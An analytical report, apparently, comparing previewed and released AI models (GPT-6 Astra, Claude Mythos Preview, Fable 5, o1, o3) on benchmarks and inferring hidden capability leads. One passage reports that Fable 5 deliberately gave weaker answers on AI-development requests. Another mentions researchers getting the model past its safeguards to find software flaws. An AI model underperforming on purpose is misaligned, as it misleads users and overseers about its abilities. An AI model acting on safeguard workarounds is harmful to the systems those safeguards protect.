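OpenAI didn't report giving the same problems to its public models, but outsiders soon tried public models themselves. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Levent Alpöge, who had earlier used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Within 24 hours, Alpöge reported that Fable had solved five of the ten, working alone from a generic prompt without internet access. Other users got both Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist, which was not one of Alpöge's five. Public models could therefore solve at least six of the ten.

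Elliot Glazer, who had led Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath, thought this supported his suspicion that Astra was not a major advance over Sol. He believed that the ten results came from a concerted effort by OpenAI to get the most out of its model, and that Sol could have achieved some of them.

Fable's five out of ten may not mean it performed half as well as Astra, because the ten problems were ones Astra had already solved. Suppose two equally good models each have a 50% chance of solving any problem on a list of 20, independently of each other. One solves about ten, and its maker announces those. The other model would solve about five of those ten on average, and so would the first if it had to start again. OpenAI didn't say how often Astra could repeat its successes, so Fable's result doesn't establish that Astra was better.

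It also doesn't establish that the models were equal. Alpöge already knew which problems an AI could solve, while OpenAI had to find them among others that its model didn't solve. thezvi compares this with Claude Mythos Preview, which found software vulnerabilities that other models could often find too once someone had pointed them to the right code. Henry Yuen, who had worked on one of the ten problems for years, gave it to the older GPT-5.5 about a month before the announcement, and the model made little progress. That suggests some improvement since GPT-5.5, but Yuen's attempt may have used less computation than OpenAI's.

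A fair comparison would give Sol or Fable OpenAI's full list of problems, including the failures, with the same budget for each. Only OpenAI has that list, and thezvi argues that it should have run this comparison with Sol.

### What could users do with GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five weeks after the announcement, in the week of 8 September according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. The company published two more results with the release, both about gaps between prime numbers. One proves that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

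First Proof tested the released version in October on ten new unpublished problems, whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long. As before, the organisers ran the systems themselves, allowed no human input and had about 30 experts grade the answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, which now included Astra among its models, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

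According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic took part this time with a scaffold called Siege, built on the public Claude Opus 5.5. A system based on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none of the problems, at a cost of about $2,000.

Users of GPT-6 Astra could therefore expect it to prove many lemmas of the kind that come up in ordinary research. Famous open problems are much harder. The best controlled evidence on them is FrontierMath Erdős, where the released Astra solved two of 68 problems with one attempt at each. With so few successes, its true success rate on such problems could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. The run cost no more than $300 per problem, which comes to at most $20,400 in total, or $10,200 per success. That is close to the table's figure for 500 attempted problems at $200 each. The problems were different, so this doesn't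 confirm the rumour, but it makes a success rate of a few per cent quite plausible.

A user could reproduce the kind of result that OpenAI announced in August, but not reliably on a problem of the user's choice. Running the released Astra several times on the original ten problems, without internet access, would test the preview directly. Because the proofs are now public, the test will work only with models whose training data ends before August 2026.

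### The October release

On 6 October, about a month after Astra's release, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to a single AI agent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or just under 6% of all those it tried. It solved special cases of another 27% of the 372.

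The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost the same as the successes, each full solution cost about 17 times as much (4,000 ÷ 234), or between $1,700 and $17,000. At least one result probably took far more computation. OpenAI said its proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, one of the most important results in the release, did not come from the standard procedure.

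A success rate also depends on who chose the problems and how much computation each one got. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The 4,000 problems probably include many that nobody would have picked for a short list, and each got a modest amount of computation, so the lower rate does not mean that the model had become worse.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of all the results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, together under 5% of the total. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

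### How far ahead was the hidden model?

FrontierMath Erdős gives outsiders a rare chance to compare an unreleased model with a released one on the same problems. Bloom chose the 68 problems in August, before anyone had solved them, so OpenAI could not have influenced the list. By 29 October, Epoch AI counted 17 as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. GPT-6 Astra had solved two in its official run.

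The internal model is probably ahead, but by less than the gap in these numbers. The 17 include solutions from other people and from Epoch AI's less systematic attempts. Astra also had to write a complete Lean proof within its budget, whereas OpenAI could publish a result with only an ordinary proof. Since more than half of the October results lacked a complete Lean proof, this rule alone could explain a good part of the difference. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it made more than one attempt at each of these problems.

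The two models may also be more closely related than their labels suggest. An "internal frontier model" could be a successor to GPT-6 Astra, or a version of it with further training and more computation. Either way, the public did not have it in October. Once it is public, Epoch AI could run it under the same $300 limit to find out how much of the difference comes from the model. Epoch AI would have to leave out any problems whose solutions had entered the training data by then.

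Other companies also had unreleased mathematical systems. By early September, Anthropic had reported work by an unreleased research version of Claude, and Google had reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios. Epoch AI observes that the most impressive results on open problems have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about their experiments. The October results are fairly good evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model was ahead of its public one, but much weaker evidence that it was ahead of the unreleased models at Anthropic and Google, because nobody has tested those on the same list.

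## How closely, and how soon, have released models matched their previews?

A previewed model can be released long before any public model matches the preview's results. OpenAI announced o3 and released it 117 days later, but 333 days passed after the announcement before a single public model tied even the lower of o3-preview's two ARC-AGI-1 scores.

The best-documented comparison is for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published detailed scores for the model without releasing it to the public, and two months later ran many of the same tests on a publicly available successor.

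### The scores of April 2026

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the partners, according to Quartz (2026).

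The table shows the main scores, along with those of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. The "public rival" is whichever of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher in April. A dash means Anthropic gave no score.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Public rival | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 80.6% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
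| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 57.7% | 77.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | – | 87.3% | 92.2% | – |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 27.1% | – | 59.0% | 54.9% | – |
| US olympiad 2026 | 42.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 94.1% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40.0% | 44.4% | 56.8% | 59.0% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, tools | 53.1% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 64.5% | – |
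| OSWorld (computer use) | 72.7% | 75.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Mythos Preview failed 6.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, about a third as many as Opus 4.6. It improved even more on the US math olympiad, which tests proof writing, but that gain mostly brought it level with GPT-5.4, which was already public and had scored 95.2%. The two models were about one point apart on the 42-point exam. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview led the best public model by 20 percentage points.

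R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that Mythos Preview outscored publicly available rivals in 17 of 18 published comparisons, by a median of 13.1 points. The scores were self-reported, and most of the rivals' scores came from their own developers, who may have used different settings.

Anthropic also scored its models on its own version of the ECI capability index. It found that their capability had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it treated as the turning point. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were still hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

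### Had the model seen the answers?

SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so the official solutions may be in a model's training data. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every attempted solution with the official one and estimate the probability that the model being tested had memorised it. Anthropic then removed every task on which any tested model's probability was above 0.7, which was 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 points of its original 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified remained.

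Some memorisation probably occurred. In one case the model reproduced the exact helper functions of the official solution, though only after working out and testing its own solution. Mythos Preview's success rate also held steady when Anthropic put the suspect tasks back in, while the older models' rates fell, possibly because Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder answers. The check relies on one Claude model to judge others, but Anthropic found similar gains on private programming tests that were not in any model's training data.

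Most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, turned up in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions so that they had new answers but were about as hard, and the model did better on these than on the originals. Anthropic couldn't do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test based on university-level questions with images, so it left that score out. On BrowseComp, the model answered 24% of questions with no tools or extended reasoning. Anthropic thinks that 15.1%, the figure for short responses only, is a better upper limit on how much the model had memorised. Even that limit is much larger than Mythos Preview's 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the test.

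The olympiad score is the best protected against leaks, because the exam took place on 21–22 March, after Anthropic had finished collecting training data. Its weakness is that three AI models marked each proof, two of them made by Anthropic. However, Gemini, the outside judge, found no fault with 58 of the 60 proofs. The MathArena project had also given Opus 4.6 a slightly higher score (47.0%) than Anthropic did (42.3%).

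### Which version did outsiders test?

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, tested an early version of the model in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's method was reaching its limit, so the estimate is more useful as a guide to the minimum than to the true figure.

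Other outside testers, whom Anthropic doesn't name, gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The early version rediscovered four of the five key ideas behind the solution, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and apply those four. They had severely limited the model's time, so it might have done better with more.

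In security tests, an early version was the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert over ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the version partners received in April was considerably stronger than the early one. The early version was little better at hacking than the public GPT-5.5, but the April version was better, although some people had argued that Mythos Preview had no advantage. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the April version on a simulation called Cooling Tower, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Cooling Tower is probably the industrial system that the early version had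 failed on.

Independent results can understate a previewed model's performance if the testers had an older version. Early independent results for o3 instead overstated the released model's performance, because outsiders first tested a stronger system than the one OpenAI released.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It estimated that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. If the trend continued, leading models would reach that level around November 2026.

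The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Partners reported far more serious flaws in April and May than in 2025, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

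### The successors

On 9 June 2026, 63 days after the preview, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went only to Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 scored close to Mythos Preview on most of the shared benchmarks, with larger improvements on tests where Mythos Preview had scored lower. On RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, the score rose from 43% to 55%. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test, it rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. The only clear drop was on SWE-bench Multimodal, where tasks include screenshots, but Mythos Preview's score there had varied by five points between trials.

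Fable 5 was the only public model in Anthropic's June comparison to match the preview on the main programming tests. It scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6%, and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, where GPT-5.5 had reached 58.6%. Its lead over the preview on SWE-bench Verified is small enough to be chance, but there is little doubt that it at least matched the preview.

In one case, a released model outscored its preview because the test setup had changed. Mythos Preview scored 79.6% on OSWorld in April, and Mythos 5 scored 85.0% in June. Between the two tests, Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool and let the model write up to 128,000 tokens per turn instead of 16,000. With those changes, Mythos Preview scored 85.4%. A reader comparing only the published reports would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

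On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a direct comparison could understate Mythos 5's performance relative to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, below the 92.1% that Mythos Preview got in April, but the preview had four hours per task. Anthropic had also changed the scaffold by June, and it left Mythos Preview's score out of the new comparison.

### What did the public receive?

Fable 5 contains the same trained model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems flag requests that seem to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Claude's abilities into another model. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic said that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5.

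Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models, a practice that *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls controversial. Within two days, Anthropic was switching these requests to an Opus model instead.

The safeguards barely changed Fable 5's SWE-bench scores but lowered its Terminal-Bench score by 3.7 points, to 84.3%. Opus 4.8, an older model, took over partway through 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench attempts. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the other attempts, switching lowered the score on the affected attempts by about 18 points on average (3.7 ÷ 0.209). That is much more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark. The tasks that trigger a switch may be especially hard for Opus 4.8, or changing models partway through may itself lower performance.

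The public did not get the previewed ability in security work. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 routes such work to Opus 4.8, so the public could expect performance of about 16.6% at best.

In a later post on Fable 5's biology restrictions, Anthropic explained that it had started with a very broad filter because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release. As a result, the public got the model earlier but with more of its capabilities restricted.

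Three days after the release, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The US Commerce Department had barred it from letting any foreign national use them, as Kahn (2026) reported, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July, 85 days after the preview. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The scores published in June predate this change, so they may slightly overstate how well the model performed for users in July. Some users complained that the model had become worse.

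Anthropic has kept the same division in later versions. It made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 in the same way. The safeguards now seem to lower performance only slightly outside the restricted subjects, as Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

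### Three earlier previews

Google announced Gemini Ultra on 6 December 2023 and said that it had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4. For its score, Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times and submitted the most common answer if enough samples agreed, while GPT-4 answered once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report shows that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with the simpler method, below GPT-4, which had been public for months.

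Six days after Google previewed Gemini Ultra, Microsoft researchers reported an MMLU score of 90.1% for GPT-4, using a scaffold that, like Google's, drew on many samples. Google released Gemini Ultra to paying subscribers on 8 February 2024, 64 days after the preview. It doesn't seem to have published a separate MMLU score for the version they received.

OpenAI's o1 came much closer to matching its announced scores. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI published scores for o1 but released only a weaker model, o1-preview. On the 2024 AIME, the unreleased o1 averaged 74% with a single sample, while o1-preview averaged 45%. When OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 84 days later, it reported 78% on the AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, the released model scored 76%, compared with 77% in September. Neither change means much, because the AIME has only 30 questions and GPQA-Diamond has 198.

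Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, while it was still training the model. It reported 73.7% on GPQA-Diamond and said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. The comparison left out models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 had already scored about 76% on GPQA-Diamond, and Google had reported 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro less than two weeks earlier.

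The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. There is no sign that Meta ever released it. Meta said it had used Behemoth to help train the smaller Llama 4 models, so some of Behemoth's ability may have reached the public through them.

### How long did the public wait?

The table gives the nearest available match for each preview. The last column shows how many days passed before a public model from any company equalled the preview's score.

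| Preview and test | Preview date | Preview score | Release date | Released score | Days to release | Days to equal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra, MMLU | 6 Dec 2023 | 90.0%, 32 samples | 8 Feb 2024 | none published | 64 | 6, with a scaffold |
| o1, AIME 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 74% | 5 Dec 2024 | 78% | 84 | 84 |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 20 Dec 2024 | 75.7%, 6 samples | 16 Apr 2025 | 60.8% | 117 | 333 |
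| o3, FrontierMath | 20 Dec 2024 | 25.2% | 16 Apr 2025 | about 10% | 117 | about 300 or fewer |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, GPQA-Diamond | 5 Apr 2025 | 73.7% | never | none | – | 0 |
| Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | 21 Jul 2025 | 35 of 42 | 1 Aug 2025 | bronze level | 11 | about a year or less |
| Mythos Preview, SWE-bench Verified | 7 Apr 2026 | 93.9% | 9 Jun 2026, as Fable 5 | 95.0% | 63 | 63 |
| Astra, ten open problems | 1 Aug 2026 | 10 solved | about 8 Sep 2026 | not rerun | about 38 | unknown |

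Only o1, o3 (on ARC-AGI-1) and Mythos Preview have scores from both before and after release on a test whose conditions are reasonably well known. Even so, the conditions for o3 differed, because o3-preview took six samples per puzzle and the released o3 took one. The one-year gap given for Deep Think is measured to a public model's result on the 2026 Olympiad, which had different problems. The outsiders who tried public models on Astra's ten problems already knew that an AI could solve them.

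The time between preview and release is a poor guide to how closely the released model will match its preview. Deep Think came out 11 days after its preview and fell short of it, while o1 took 84 days and matched its preview.

How the company obtained the preview score seems to matter more. The o1 and Mythos Preview scores came from single attempts with ordinary settings, and publicly available models matched them as soon as the company released its model. Most previews that used extra samples or undisclosed compute were not matched at release. The results for o3 suggest that this isn't just a difference between models. The released version scored 15 points lower than the preview on ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4 points lower on GPQA-Diamond (83.3%, down from 87.7%) and under 3 points lower on SWE-bench Verified (69.1%, down from 71.7%).

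No simple rule predicts how long a public model will take to match a preview. Gemini Ultra's preview score relied on extra samples, yet a public model matched it in under a week because Microsoft's researchers could use extra samples too. Outsiders can match a high-compute preview early if they are willing to use similar computation on a model they already have.

The median wait for the seven models in the table was 64 days, counting Behemoth as never released. Six of the seven came out within four months. The seven are not a random sample, because people remember the previews of models that later became important products, so the share that companies quietly abandon is probably higher than one in seven. Even if the sample were random, the true share released within four months could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

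## What should a rival infer from a preview, or from silence?

A rival has to decide how to respond to a preview weeks or months before it can test the model. If a competitor publishes nothing, the rival still has to guess what that competitor has. Either way, the inference depends on how likely the competitor would be to act as it did if it were ahead, compared with if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two probabilities with the rival's earlier belief about whether the competitor was ahead.

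### An example with invented numbers

Company B starts with an estimate, called a prior, of a 0.3 chance that company A is well ahead of it. B also thinks the probability that A would announce a striking result in the next three months is 0.6 if A is well ahead and 0.2 if it is not.

If A makes an announcement, B's new estimate is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

If A stays silent, B does the same calculation with the chances of silence, which are 0.4 and 0.8:

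(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

If instead heavy test-time compute would let A announce a striking result with probability 0.5 even when it is not ahead, with the other assumptions unchanged, an announcement raises B's estimate only to 0.34. The same headline would then be almost useless as evidence of a lead. Trying many variants and publishing the best one has a similar effect, because it also makes striking results easier to get for a company that isn't ahead.

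The last row of the table shows a different kind of company, one that tends to hide its best work.

| B's view of A | Chance of announcing if ahead | Chance if not ahead | Estimate after an announcement | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking results are hard to get without a lead | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Heavy compute can produce them | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| A hides its best work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

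With a secretive company, silence should worry B more than an announcement. B can't know which row applies without some idea of A's motives.

In every row, B's two possible estimates average 0.3 when weighted by how often each would occur. In the first row, A announces 32% of the time, and 0.32 × 0.56 + 0.68 × 0.18 is about 0.3. So if an announcement raises B's estimate, silence must lower it. But a short silence should lower it only slightly. If A's chance of announcing is spread evenly over the three months, one silent week lowers B's estimate from 0.30 to 0.29.

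According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 topped the group's capability index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. This history is some evidence against a high prior for a very long lead. However, the index ranks models only after someone has published their scores, so it misses any lead a model holds before then. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other improvements before it released GPT-4, and a rival that took its silence during those months as reassurance would have been badly wrong.

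### When is silence bad news?

Economists have studied a similar problem in which firms can choose whether to reveal the quality of their products. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers would take a firm's silence as a sign of low quality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument.

Suppose, for example, that many companies have hidden models between 0 and 12 months ahead of the best public model, with every lead in that range equally likely. Each company wants outsiders to think its lead is large, and can prove its true lead without giving anything up. If they all stay silent, outsiders will assume the average lead, six months, so every company with a longer lead will reveal it. Outsiders will then assume that the remaining companies have an average lead of three months, so every company with a lead above three months will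 reveal it too. This continues until the only companies still silent are those with no lead.

The argument requires outsiders to know that each company has something to reveal. In 1985, Ronald Dye showed that some firms can stay silent if outsiders think they may not have the information. In the example, suppose half the companies haven't finished testing their models and don't know their own leads. If a company that has measured a disappointing lead stays silent, outsiders can't tell it apart from them. The process then stops at about five months. Out of 100 companies, the silent ones would be the 50 that haven't finished testing, whose leads average six months, and about 21 that have finished and found leads below five months, which average 2.5 months. The average lead across both groups is about five months, so a company that knows it has a four-month lead looks better by saying nothing.

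Silence protects a company in Dye's argument only if outsiders think its untested model might be good. If companies are usually silent because they have no new model, outsiders will assume that a silent company has almost no lead, and any company with a real lead will want to prove it. So outsiders can more easily excuse silence from a company they know is training a large model than from one that shows no sign of it.

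Disclosure can also harm a company, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. If revealing a lead does as much harm as losing two months of it, only companies with leads above four months will disclose them. The silent companies have leads of zero to four months, averaging two, so a company with a lead of exactly four months benefits equally from disclosure and silence (4 − 2 = 2). If the harm equals a loss of six months or more, no company discloses its lead, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

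In this model, announcing results does the same harm to every company, so the weaker ones stay silent. For AI companies, the harm probably rises with the AI model's ability, since a much better model gives rivals more to copy and regulators more to worry about. In that case, some of the strongest companies may also stay silent, and B would be in the third row of the table.

A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear, a case the CLS Blue Sky Blog discusses. Investors may welcome a large jump in a model's ability that alarms officials. A company that can't predict which reaction will matter more may find silence safer, whatever its results.

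The unravelling argument applies much better to test conditions than to hidden models. A company always knows how many samples it took and can report the number with almost no effort. A company that took only one has every reason to say so, so readers should lean towards assuming that a score published without its settings used extra compute. Carelessness is another possible explanation, since companies often prepare results in a rush before a launch. But if a company states its settings for some scores and omits them for the most impressive one, carelessness is a less likely explanation.

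### What does a company gain from announcing?

Money is an obvious motive for a preview. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI industry in which investors and other funders give more to developers with high scores, who then spend the extra money on further development. A company's published score can never fall in the simulation, to imitate how developers report results. These are assumptions, not findings, but they show why a company might publish a high score as soon as it has one. A preview may also attract researchers who want to work with the best models, and persuade customers to wait for a product instead of signing with a competitor.

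A company can have these reasons to announce early without being ahead. One that has fallen behind may need investors and recruits more urgently than the leader does, which raises the chance that it will announce. A company also doesn't need a lead to pre-empt a rival. If two companies expect to report the same achievement in the same week, both have a reason to go first, and outsiders can infer little from the order about which company is ahead, as with the two Olympiad announcements of July 2025.

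Some motives make an announcement stronger evidence of a model's ability. Anthropic wanted software makers to fix the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, so its announcement invited dozens of outside engineers to check whether the flaws were real. That would have been a poor plan if the model were ordinary. Epoch AI later found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Spending on the search for flaws must account for part of that rise, but a rival could observe the rise without relying on Anthropic's scores.

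### What does it gain from silence?

The simplest reason for silence is to keep an advantage. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with exclusive access to a system that speeds up research has a strong reason to guard it, and that some important systems may never reach the public. It also warns that foreign governments may try to steal internal models, and an announcement would show them which company to target.

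Even routine details about an internal model can reveal sensitive information. According to Charnock and colleagues, describing how the model relates to public ones could reveal a new training run long before release, and describing how staff use it could suggest new uses to competitors. A company that admits its models work with little human oversight may attract regulators' attention. Sarma and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from shared measurements of how far AI has automated AI research, but no company wants to publish its own first.

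*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* notes that companies could sell weaker versions of their models while keeping the full capabilities for themselves. A rival would then see regular product launches and no obvious silence. Interviewees in the study discussed keeping the strongest models internal, and one called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

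### Too high for the product, too low for the company

A preview often overstates what customers will soon be able to buy, as o3's did on ARC-AGI-1. It may still understate what the company has, because training continues after the tests and the company may have a newer model it hasn't mentioned. Some of the disagreement about whether previews make AI look better or worse than it is comes from confusing these two questions.

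After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, declared that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, had been "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the commentator Prinz's reply that this conclusion rested on OpenAI's choice to give the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model. OpenAI could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or to the unreleased model that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

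One commenter on Redwood Research's blog concluded from Altman's warning about the Olympiad model that GPT-5 might be significantly behind what OpenAI had. Another suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, undercut Anthropic's prices, and avoid alarming the public.

Prinz was right that a product doesn't show the limit of its maker's ability, but that doesn't justify dismissing every disappointing release. A company with a much better model usually has commercial reasons to sell it, so a weak product is some evidence against a large hidden lead. That evidence is weaker if the hidden model would be expensive to serve or if the company thinks it is risky.

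Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that companies increasingly hold internal systems "considerably ahead" of public ones, and gives the Olympiad model as an example. At the start of April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* that the best public models could complete tasks of a little over an hour with 80% reliability, and the best internal ones tasks of a little under two hours. That difference is less than one doubling. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the length of task that models can complete at that reliability doubles every three or four months, so Greenblatt's guess implies a gap of less than four months.

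Greenblatt wrote this just before Anthropic published the Mythos Preview scores, which allow a better measurement. Nine days after the preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and placed both models on its own version of the ECI capability index. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. The line was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the unreleased Mythos Preview was about four months of normal progress ahead of the public Opus 4.7.

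Those figures compare Anthropic only with its own past, so they don't show how far ahead of its rivals it was. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports that the writer Ramez Naam tried to place Mythos Preview on the public version of the index. Naam concluded that Anthropic had moved from well below OpenAI to narrowly ahead, but that progress across the industry had not accelerated. Greenblatt doubted that the analysis was meaningful, and *Over eight months of progress in two* noted a likely error in one of the older scores. Even so, Naam's comparison is the right one for a rival, because a company can improve greatly on its own earlier models and still only catch up with its competitors.

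### How have forecasters responded?

Professional forecasters have generally given more weight to models they can test than to announcements. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Their main reasons were new measurements of the public models Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a faster trend in the length of tasks that models can complete.

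They also gave some weight, though not much, to statements by company researchers who expected automated AI research even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at the AI companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do expect it must be at least some evidence for it. The same reasoning explains why B's two estimates average out to its prior.

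The Mythos Preview announcement was a harder case because it included a claim about Anthropic itself. The company reported that technical staff had estimated, on average, that the model made them four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that if this meant AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, his median forecast for an Automated Coder would fall from about four years away to 1.3 years.

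He did not make that change, because he thought the claim, read that way, was very unlikely to be true. His own estimate was a speed-up of about 1.55 times. Faster staff also don't speed up AI progress by the same factor, since researchers need computing power for experiments. In Greenblatt's rough model, the pace of research rises with the speed-up to the power of 0.55, and research accounts for two thirds of AI progress:

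pace of AI progress = 2/3 × (speed-up)^0.55 + 1/3

A fourfold speed-up makes progress about 1.75 times as fast, while a 1.55-fold speed-up makes it about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold speed-up, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Greenblatt's formula puts the required speed-up at 5.3-fold. Two readers could therefore accept the same survey and still disagree sharply about how close Anthropic was to a dramatic acceleration.

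Anthropic gave more details of the survey when it released Opus 4.7. The survey was an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Staff chose from a list of options, and the question included an example of 1.25 times that may have influenced them. Anthropic warned against treating quick reactions as reliable figures.

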